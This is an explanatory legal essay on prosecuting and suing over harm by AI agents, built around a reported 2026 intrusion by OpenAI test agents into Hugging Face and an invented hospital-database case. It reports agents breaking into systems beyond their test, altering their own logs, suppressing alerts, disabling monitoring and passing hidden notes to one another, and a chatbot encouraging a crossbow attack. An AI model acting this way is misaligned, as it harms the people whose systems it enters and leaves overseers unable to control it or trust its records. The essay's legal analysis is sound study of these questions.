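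Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation, and is not seeking damages, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Hugging Face is not a party. The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law, in this case the state's hacking statute.

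That choice raises the fault problem again, since the California hacking statute punishes people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission or cause such access. LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm on its own. Barring that defence does not prove that OpenAI knew anything. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It may also dispute whether LASST has suffered a loss of its own, though California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it had to divert resources to deal with an unlawful practice.

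California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided most of this difficulty by bringing a civil claim. The state's suit of 16 November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about how carefully it ran its tests. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Foreseeability matters a great deal in a civil claim, though it would not prove a hacking charge.

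Public nuisance means an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory fouling a town's air. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing that it was hazardous. If a court took the same approach to OpenAI, the warnings in May and June and the 80 losses of control would be directly relevant to whether the company knew of the hazard, although none of them would show that anyone intended a break-in.

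One weakness of the theory is that lead paint stays on the wall, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, so the state must show a continuing danger. The state tries to do this in its complaint by listing other incidents, including one in which agents got administrator access to important OpenAI systems. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can answer that it has improved its safeguards since July, which would weaken the case for an injunction if the judge believes it.

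The deception claim may be easier to prove. Prosecutors in a hacking case would need to establish what OpenAI's staff intended, but here the state can compare what the company told the public about its tests with what happened in them. California wants an injunction, the profits from the practices it complains of, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total up to $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as a violation, and up to $42.5 million if it counted each of the 17,000 recorded events. They could be far higher if it counted each Californian who relied on a misleading statement.

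OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The fact that other laboratories had the same problem is no defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests, and it may help the state show that the danger was well known.

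The suit could also produce evidence that investigators have so far lacked. Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, and according to the complaint, the company returned mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. In a civil case the state can ask the judge to order the company to hand over internal messages and make its employees testify under oath. Those messages might show whether any of the staff who let the test continue in June had any idea where it would lead, and federal prosecutors could then read them too.

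## Should companies or AI systems be prosecuted?

A hacking charge over the Hugging Face intrusion would fail unless somebody at OpenAI had meant the agents to get in. Most serious offences require a guilty person, even when the defendant is a company. Legal scholars have proposed several ways around this requirement, including treating an AI agent as an employee and punishing the agent itself.

### How courts convict a company

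A company has no body or mind, so courts treat the acts and thoughts of certain people as the company's own. Under US federal law, these people include any employee acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". The Supreme Court applied it to criminal law in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railway manager paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The rule applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier, although his managers had told him not to. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

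English law is narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket displayed washing powder at a higher price than its posters promised because the store manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager's mistake was not Tesco's, since only people at the top of a company were its "directing mind and will". The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the test for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes, so that a company is now guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. A senior manager has a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, so a regional director might count but the manager of one shop would not. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a clause extending the test to every offence.

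Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that both systems require a human with a guilty mind. The American rule can attribute an employee's crime to the company, but only if an employee has committed one.

Companies are easier to prosecute for deaths than for damage to data or money. Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court can convict a company because its senior management organised its work so badly that somebody died, without proof that any one person is guilty. In California, the power company PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a neglected power line started a wildfire. Prosecutors could therefore already bring a case over some deaths that an AI system caused.

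### A damaged hospital database

An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. A company called Calder builds AI agents for office work. It asks one of them to remove duplicate entries from a practice copy of a patient database, on a test network that Calder believes is closed. The network has one open connection, through which the agent finds a real hospital's database. The agent gets in with an old password left in the practice files and merges the records of 4,000 patients. The hospital postpones 30 operations and spends £2 million restoring its data.

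Nobody at Calder knows until the hospital calls. But five weeks earlier, an engineer reported that another agent had reached the internet from the same network, and the team leader let the tests continue.

Calder probably committed no crime in either country. As in the Hugging Face case, the hacking statutes do not cover a team leader who was careless, or even reckless, about where an agent might go. The English senior-manager test makes no difference, because nobody at any level had the necessary state of mind.

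### Treating the agent as an employee

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would change the rule that a company can act only through human beings. As Slabe describes the proposal, an AI system's conduct should count as the company's if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. A court would infer the guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Calder controlled the agent and was testing it for its own purposes, so the break-in would count as Calder's act. The earlier escape might help to show a pattern, though that would make only two incidents.

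Software cannot commit a crime, which gives companies an incentive to use it for risky work. The proposal would remove that incentive. It would also apply existing law on corporate fines and probation, without requiring a new set of offences.

Slabe objects that the rule attributes the agent's conduct to Calder no matter how good Calder's safeguards were, and that prosecutors would still have to fit the agent's behaviour into the definition of an existing crime. Slabe adds that a pattern may be difficult to establish. METR, which examined the Hugging Face agents, has described how complex and expensive it would be to investigate one.

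American law already treats human employees in the same way, which weakens the objection about safeguards. Hilton was convicted despite its instructions to its purchasing agent. Prosecutors consider a company's precautions when they decide whether to bring charges, and judges may reduce the fine because of them. The question of the guilty mind is more serious. If an AI agent's persistence is enough to show intention, a court would attribute to Calder a state of mind that no person had. Hallevy's model of direct liability has much the same difficulty, though here the company would pay the fine.

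### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, would blame the company for its own failure instead. British law already does this for some crimes. Under section 199 of the 2023 Act, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Parliament had earlier created similar offences for bribery and tax evasion.

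Section 199 would not apply to Calder, and not only because nobody was defrauded. It still depends on a crime by a human being or another legal person, and the company's failure is added to that crime. Slabe replaces the crime with a harm. The prosecution would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute;
- the defendant had developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

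The prosecution would not have to prove knowledge or intent. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

Calder would have great trouble with that defence. It could argue that it thought the network was closed, but the jury would hear that an engineer had reported a leak and nobody had repaired it. The trial would be about Calder's safeguards, as Slabe intends.

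The main objection is that the defendant has to prove its innocence. Suppose the jurors think there is a 40% chance that Calder's precautions were reasonable. If the prosecution had to prove carelessness, the jurors would have to acquit, because they could not be sure that Calder was careless. Under Slabe's offence they would convict, because Calder has not shown that its precautions were more likely than not reasonable.

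Slabe replies that whoever holds the evidence should bear the burden of proof, and Calder knows far more about its own test network than a prosecutor could. English courts have accepted this reasoning in workplace safety cases. An employer who exposes staff to danger must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, and in *R v Davies* (2002) the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence. American courts also let legislatures make the accused prove some defences, provided the defence doesn't merely deny something the prosecution has to prove.

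Slabe's American precedents are less helpful. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food that rats had contaminated in a warehouse. The government did not have to prove that either man knew about the offence. Under *Park*, an executive can argue that he was powerless to prevent the offence. He needs only to produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. This is considerably more generous to the defendant than Slabe's defence. Slabe also cites the federal crime behind TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024, failure to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, but that crime requires wilfulness.

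Another worry is that the offence would discourage careful companies, because nobody yet knows what a jury would consider reasonable. Slabe says a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about". This is too optimistic for the first few cases. However, prosecutors would probably begin with companies that had ignored warnings, and official guidance could remove much of the uncertainty.

The effect on disclosure may be worse. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by voluntarily searching its own records. A company that could be prosecuted over what it finds might prefer not to search. Legislators would need to require reporting and give some credit to companies that come forward.

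Slabe's definition of the defendant is also too narrow. If one company develops an agent and another deploys it, neither has "developed and deployed" it, so both could escape liability. The offence fits a laboratory testing its own models, but not a hospital that buys an agent from one company and hires another to run it.

### Liability without fault

A legislature could instead make companies guilty of causing the harm, however careful they had been. Calder would then be convicted even if the experts it had paid to check the network had found nothing wrong.

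Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for serious crimes because a conviction expresses condemnation, and would mean less if a company that had done everything right could be convicted. The US Supreme Court has mostly limited strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Slabe also argues that strict liability usually applies to activities with few benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, whereas AI has many uses. This last argument is weak, because the strict liability cases *Dotterweich* and *Park* concerned medicines and food, which are also widely useful.

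Strict liability is much easier to justify in tort, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries. The law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the damage its systems caused even if it had not been negligent, so the hospital could recover its £2 million without arguing over Calder's safeguards. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and would allow extra damages where an accident shows that something much worse could have happened.

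Suppose Calder has a 2% chance each year of causing a £20 million accident, and can reduce this to 0.5% by spending £150,000 a year on independent checks. The checks cut the average yearly harm from £400,000 to £100,000, so they are worth buying under either a negligence rule or a strict one. If Calder buys the checks, it pays nothing more under the negligence rule, but under the strict rule it also pays an average of £100,000 a year for the accidents that still happen. It would then give up testing only if the tests were worth less to it than £250,000 a year, the full cost of the checks and the harm, which seems reasonable. A criminal conviction could cost the company far more than the harm, for instance by losing it government contracts, and so could deter useful work too.

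Damages also have limits, because a victim may prefer not to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A criminal court can act without the victim's consent, and could order a company to withdraw a model or put the company on probation with a supervised safety programme.

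The next table compares how the rules would treat three versions of Calder. The careful version had no warning and had paid for an outside check. The warned version is the company in the original example. In the third version, an engineer sees the agent enter the hospital's system and keeps the test running to find out what it will do.

| Rule | Careful | Warned | Engineer watched |
|---|---|---|---|
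| Present US law | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Present English law | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if the engineer is a senior manager |
| Diamantis | Unlikely to be guilty, without a pattern | Possibly guilty | Probably guilty |
| Slabe | Not guilty, if it proves its precautions | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Strict criminal liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Weil's tort rule | Pays damages | Pays damages | Pays damages |

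Of the criminal rules, only Slabe's offence clearly distinguishes the careful company from the one that had been warned. It would work best alongside Weil's rule, which would compensate the hospital whether or not a jury thought Calder was to blame.

### Agents that hire people

Calder's agent needed only a network connection. An agent can also pay people to do physical work, and Krook's paper on AI "criminal masterminds" is mostly about this. People already do small jobs for pay through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, and a site called RentAHuman lets AI agents post jobs directly. One agent advertised for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona.

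In Krook's main scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people to register a company, arrange its finances and hold meetings, and the user finds out weeks later. Each worker is guilty only if they knew enough about the scheme. A worker who knew nothing is what the law calls an innocent agent, like the wife in the old English case *Saunders and Archer*. Her husband gave her a poisoned apple, intending to kill her, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court held the husband guilty of murder because he had set events in motion. In the pyramid scheme, the organiser is an AI agent, which the law can't hold guilty.

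Krook considers five such scenarios, with four parties in each (user, agent, developer and worker). Of the 20 parties, he finds one clearly guilty, ten whose guilt depends on what they knew or on whether they were negligent, and nine not liable. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the AI agent accounts for five of the nine. In one scenario, a bank robber uses an agent to plan a robbery, and it matters little that the agent is not liable when the robber is clearly guilty.

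If the user is anonymous, though, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, and Krook expects a strong incentive to find a way to blame them. He suggests that workers may come to owe a duty of care, which would make it negligent to accept a huge money transfer from an agent without asking questions. The example is sensible, because people who launder money already get offers like this. But for ordinary-looking jobs, such as driving a van, the duty would require workers to suspect almost anyone who hires them through an app.

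Krook considers making it an offence for users to "jailbreak" a model, or get past its safety rules. This could allow prosecution before any harm was done, but it would also cover researchers who break the rules to test them. Krook acknowledges the difficulty and proposes an offence based on intent. He also compares releasing an agent with letting an animal escape. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, but the keeper of a dog is generally liable only if he knew of the trait that made it dangerous. If the law treated AI agents like tigers, users would be liable for any harm their agents did, whereas if it treated them like dogs, a user could argue that the agent had never caused harm before.

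Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers, covering risks to society as a whole, by analogy with chemical pollution. Krook also proposes wider use of "systems intentionality", an Australian idea that a company's policies and working methods can show its state of mind. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a training college that had removed checks protecting people from unwanted enrolments. It was a civil case, but similar reasoning would suit Calder. A company that keeps testing on a leaking network has arguably made recklessness part of its working methods. To convict it, prosecutors would still need an offence for which recklessness is enough.

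None of the user offences would affect the hospital case, since the developer was running the agent itself.

### Punishing the system

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot companion about his plan, and it had called the idea "very wise" and told him he could do it. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that this encouragement had contributed to the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot or its provider was to blame. Krook argues that a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

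Some scholars take the idea of convicting the software seriously. They point out that the law already treats companies as persons, and a company doesn't have a mind either. Ying Hu argued in *Robot Criminals* (2019) that a robot could be criminally liable if it can make moral decisions, act on them and explain its reasons to people. In Hu's view, labelling the robot a criminal would condemn the wrong and might comfort the victims, even where no human was sufficiently at fault. Hu would keep the humans liable too, which addresses the concern that companies would use a convicted machine as a scapegoat.

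In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch built a similar case for punishing AI, drawing on corporate and strict liability, but then rejected it. They concluded that the legal changes would be too radical and costly, and that modest reforms aimed at people, together with wider civil liability, would work better. In 2016, Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend had also opposed punishing robots. They argued that a robot cannot see itself as morally responsible or understand what punishment means.

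The comparison between AI systems and companies fails when it comes to punishment. A fine reaches a company's shareholders and a conviction can end its managers' careers, even though the company itself has "no soul to damn and no body to kick", an old phrase that Slabe repeats. Punishing an AI system could affect such people only through the company behind it, which the court could have punished directly.

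Krook adds that it is hard to decide which system to punish. If a court deletes the copy of the agent that damaged the hospital's records, Calder can start another with the same tendencies in seconds. If the court bans the whole model, it also shuts down thousands of copies that did nothing wrong. Giving each agent an identity number does not solve this, because a new copy can have a new number.

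One reply, which Krook discusses, is the "algorithmic corporation", a single legal entity that would group a user's agents together. It would have a human owner, make contracts and hold money, so a court could fine it into bankruptcy. That might help to trace responsibility and pay victims. But the money would come from the owner, who would be the person with a reason to prevent the next offence. Retraining a model so that it stops breaking into computers would change every future copy, but this is a repair that Calder could make without a trial.

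### Agents built to obey the law

Punishment comes after the harm, but O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should obey the law from the start, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to its user only within the law and refuse illegal orders. The law would place duties directly on agents and require developers to build agents that meet them. Nobody would need to translate statutes into computer code, because current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

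O'Keefe and colleagues present the idea as a complement to holding people liable. Their strongest example is government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Some human officials refuse unlawful orders, but a government staffed by "AI henchmen", their term for agents that obey any order, would lose that safeguard.

Copying makes punishment useless, but it also means that a developer that trains one model to obey the law has trained every copy. This training may not be enough if an agent mistakes a real system for a test. In the hospital case, Calder's agent was meant to be working on a practice database, and even a perfectly law-abiding agent might have altered the hospital's records if it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic had given its models similarly wrong information about their tests.

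An instruction to obey the law may also fail. If an agent altered its records, as the agents at Hugging Face did, an inspector would struggle to tell whether it was obeying the law or only appeared to be. The design requirement could still be useful, provided somebody is answerable when it fails. For Calder, a regulator or Slabe's criminal court would ask what the company had done to check.

### What legislators have proposed

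American bills mostly favour civil liability. In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, put forward the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would create a federal system of product liability for AI, which the bill's findings present as an incentive for safety (reproduced by congress.wiki). A 2025 Republican bill, the RISE Act, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose enough about their models (VentureBeat, 2025, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*).

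The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, comes closest to Weil's proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A claimant would therefore not have to show that anyone at the company meant the harm. The hospital looks like the kind of third party the clause is meant to protect. Calder's liability would then depend on whether the final text excuses developers who show that they took care, and on whether a company as small as Calder counts as a developer of frontier AI.

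The draft's sponsors describe a regulatory law, not a criminal one. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and states' ability to adopt stronger rules. Civil penalties go to the government, so they don't depend on a victim willing to sue, but they carry less condemnation than a conviction.

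Part of Slabe's idea has come up in the Senate, but not as criminal law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Companies would have to show their precautions, as under Slabe's defence, but they could be asked to do so before an accident happened. Florida's attorney general is the main official asking for criminal penalties.

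The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove civil claims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents with AI agents, including calls for it to cover harm during testing.

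## Tracing the offender and obtaining AI records

The rules for holding Calder liable all assume that the hospital knows Calder was involved. The agent got in with an old password, so the hospital's logs would at first show only a login by the password's owner. Someone would have to trace the damage from the database to the agent, and then to the company running it.

### Five days without a suspect

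On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected a break-in by an autonomous AI system earlier that week. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had informed law enforcement and had a detailed log of the attack, but did not know which model had powered the agents. It also could not tell whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safety rules or used an open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

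The logs showed what the agents did but not who ran them. The agents worked from many short-lived computing environments and sent instructions through ordinary public web services. They also kept stolen credentials in a storage account belonging to an uninvolved customer whose login details were already public, so tracing the account holder would have led an investigator to another victim.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in it. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The analysis reconstructed the attack but did not identify the attacker.

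OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack by comparing records. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents inside its systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from the storage account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

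Neither company could have proved the link alone, and a criminal would not have got in touch. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that a victim may have to notify regulators, clients and insurers before it knows whether the intruder was a criminal gang, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had correctly suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but no prosecutor could have charged anyone on that basis.

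### What each system leaves behind

The available records depend mainly on where the model runs.

| System | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Prompts and replies, email address or phone number, login times, internet addresses, payment details | The provider, with copies on the user's devices |
| AI agent using a hosted model | The same, plus a log of each tool the agent used and what came back | The provider, the firm whose software runs the agent, and every website or bank it dealt with |
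| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Model files and any prompts or outputs the user saved | The user; the download site may know who fetched the model |

Police often turn to AI records late in an investigation. Those looking for the Leeds caller would start with his phone number and the bank account that received the £4,000, because the mother can provide both. The cloning firm can help once they have a suspect or know which program he used. Its records might then show that the student's clip was uploaded from his account an hour before the call.

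Prompts can also help identify an account. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. The administrator of a child abuse site had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some harmless prompts. Investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had typed them, but by then they had largely identified the man from what he had said about his life.

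For agents, the tool log is the most valuable record because it can show whether the user gave a criminal instruction or the agent chose the method. The log may be incomplete, since agents can alter it, as those in the Hugging Face attack did. However, OpenAI also stores the models' written reasoning, and found that the models had openly described their attempts to tamper with the logs there. It therefore helps to have several records of the same event in different places.

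AI companies keep chats for a limited time. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to delete a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless the company had a legal or security reason to keep it. Anthropic's policy from autumn 2025 was to keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days if not. It could keep chats that broke its rules for up to two years. Courts can order companies to keep chats for longer. In May 2025 a federal court hearing newspapers' copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended for new chats in September.

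### Which order obtains them

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a stronger justification for more private records. Prosecutors can get a customer's name, connection times, internet address and payment details with a subpoena, which they can issue without a judge's approval. For other account records, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. For the content of messages, they need a search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the messages contain evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can also require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and renew the request once, while they apply for an order or warrant.

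Congress wrote the Act for email and remote data storage, and courts have not settled how well it fits conversations with a program. OpenAI cited it when asking a court to seal the Tumbler Ridge killer's chats, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026). A prosecutor would be wise to get a warrant for prompts and tool logs whether or not the Act applies, because a court might otherwise exclude them.

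In England, police would normally ask a judge for a production order under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 to obtain confidential records from a company. In both countries, searching the suspect's phone may be simpler, because the chat history is often easy to open there.

### Where the trail stops

Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own laptop leaves no prompt log with a provider. Prosecutors say Steven Anderegg made his images this way. The case against him began when Instagram reported messages he had sent to a minor. If an offender never contacts anyone, police may have no reason to examine the laptop.

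Even if police seize a suspect's device, encryption may keep them out. British police can require a suspect to hand over the key under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Refusing is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency, so someone facing ten years for fraud may prefer to refuse. American courts disagree about whether the right against self-incrimination protects a suspect who refuses to give a password.

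Tracing a message to an account doesn't show who typed it. A family may share one subscription, a thief may use a stranger's, and one person may have several accounts. According to Lee, the Tumbler Ridge killer had a second account that stayed active after OpenAI banned the first. To show who typed a particular message, prosecutors need further evidence, such as the phone's location at the time, a fingerprint unlock just before, or a personal detail in the chat that only one member of the household would know.

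### The states' letter to OpenAI

Companies often destroy evidence when they rebuild infected computers and delete whatever the intruder left. Drawing on a presentation by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 4 July, after agents had overloaded an internal system, the company deleted the messages the agents had been leaving for one another. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, so OpenAI may have seen no reason to keep them.

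On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI by letter to preserve 11 categories of records (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Some cover the agents, including any notes they left "for future versions" of themselves. Others, more useful to a prosecutor, cover what staff knew about earlier intrusions, what complaints or recommendations they made about safeguards, and who those staff were.

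The letter was a request to keep records, not an order to hand them over. It warned of sanctions for spoliation, the destruction of evidence relevant to a lawsuit. In federal civil cases, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. Deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A company that expects a lawsuit usually has a duty to preserve evidence even without a letter, but receiving one makes it very hard for the company to claim later that it did not expect a lawsuit.

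Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A victim without subpoena power has to request the records. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Delangue personally asked OpenAI to release the agents' records with sensitive parts removed.

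### What a question can prove

Prosecutors want chats mainly as evidence of what a defendant knew or intended. In February 2026, police in Seoul were investigating a woman over the deaths of two men who had accepted drinks from her. She admitted putting sedatives in the drinks but denied knowing that they would kill. Police had first accused her of causing injury resulting in death, but changed the accusation to murder after finding that she had asked ChatGPT whether sleeping pills taken with alcohol could kill someone. The question is good evidence that she had considered the danger, though it does not show that she wanted anyone to die.

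A suspect's questions to a chatbot can be hard to interpret. In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a fire that later became the Palisades Fire, and he pleaded not guilty. Investigators cited a picture of a burning forest and a fleeing crowd that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. They also cited his question, typed on the night of the fire, about whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. The picture is weak evidence, because people often ask for pictures of disasters. The question could have come from a frightened smoker or, as investigators argued, from someone preparing an innocent explanation.

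What a suspect tells a chatbot after a crime can amount to a confession. Police in Missouri said that a student charged in 2025 with damaging cars in a university car park had described the damage to ChatGPT and asked whether anyone could identify him. A jury would find those messages easier to interpret than a picture of a fire.

A chat log has an advantage over a list of web searches because people often tell a chatbot why they are asking. But they also use chatbots to write fiction, play roles and test what the chatbot will answer. The chatbot may have written the most incriminating passage, such as a numbered plan, in reply to a vague question, and the log doesn't show that the user read it or adopted it. Jurors therefore need to see the whole conversation. In American federal courts, if prosecutors introduce only part of it, the defence can have the rest introduced where fairness requires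 it.

Planning with a chatbot is also rarely a crime in itself. In English law, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and the *Model Penal Code* requires a substantial step towards the crime. Conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, and a chatbot is not a person. A chat log that may not support a charge by itself may be powerful evidence if the user goes on to act. In the Florida State University case, the murder charges concern the shooting, and the chats are evidence about it.

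### Are the chats privileged?

Conversations between a client and a lawyer are legally confidential, and American courts separately protect "work product", material that people prepare for litigation. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, claimed both protections for his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A grand jury had charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording conversations in which he had worked out possible defences after learning he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not told him to do this.

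The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave three reasons why lawyer–client privilege did not apply:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators.
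- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it cannot give any, and sending the results to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

Rakoff called the last of these a closer question. He wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, the tool might have counted as their agent, as an accountant working for a lawyer sometimes does. He rejected the work-product claim because the documents neither came from the lawyers nor reflected their strategy.

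On the same day, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* describes the case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a plaintiff without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her lawsuit. A federal court in Colorado took a similar view in March, in *Morgan v. V2X*. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the reasoning is that a litigant loses work-product protection by giving the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it, and that typing it into a chatbot does neither.

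In *Tate Group v. Legacy*, a Texas judge read the disputed chats privately, then followed those decisions and expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations* emphasises that the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party". According to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable*, the protection covered most of the chats but not all.

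The contrary rulings are all civil and mostly concern work product, so they don't undermine Rakoff's main point about privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends that part of the ruling, arguing that a chatbot is more like a partner in a conversation than a word processor. Claude is not a lawyer, which seems enough to decide the privilege question. Rakoff's argument from the privacy policy is weaker, because email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages in some circumstances, and an email to a lawyer is still privileged.

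Rakoff's view of work product is more open to challenge. The federal rule for civil cases also protects what a party prepares, with or without a lawyer. A criminal rule excuses defendants from handing over documents they made for their own defence, but Rakoff held that it did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents under a warrant instead of requesting them before trial. On his reasoning, prosecutors could obtain through a search the same notes that a defendant could refuse to hand over on request.

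The dispute affects few criminal investigations, because someone who asks a chatbot how to clone a voice is not seeking advice from a lawyer or preparing for trial, so neither protection would apply in any of these courts. It matters a great deal, however, to a suspect who asks a chatbot how to answer the charges.

### Requests to another country

If the Leeds caller used an American cloning service, British police could send a British judge's order straight to the company, under an agreement between the two countries in force since October 2022. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, as fraud does, and the order may not target an American or anyone in the United States. The older route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence. That can take many months, by which time a deleted chat may be gone.

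The European Union has a similar system for its members. Under its e-evidence regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, authorities in one country can order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. They can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days. The regulation covers communication services and services for which storing data is a defining feature. A chatbot that keeps a searchable history might qualify, but a provider could argue that its main service is answering questions.

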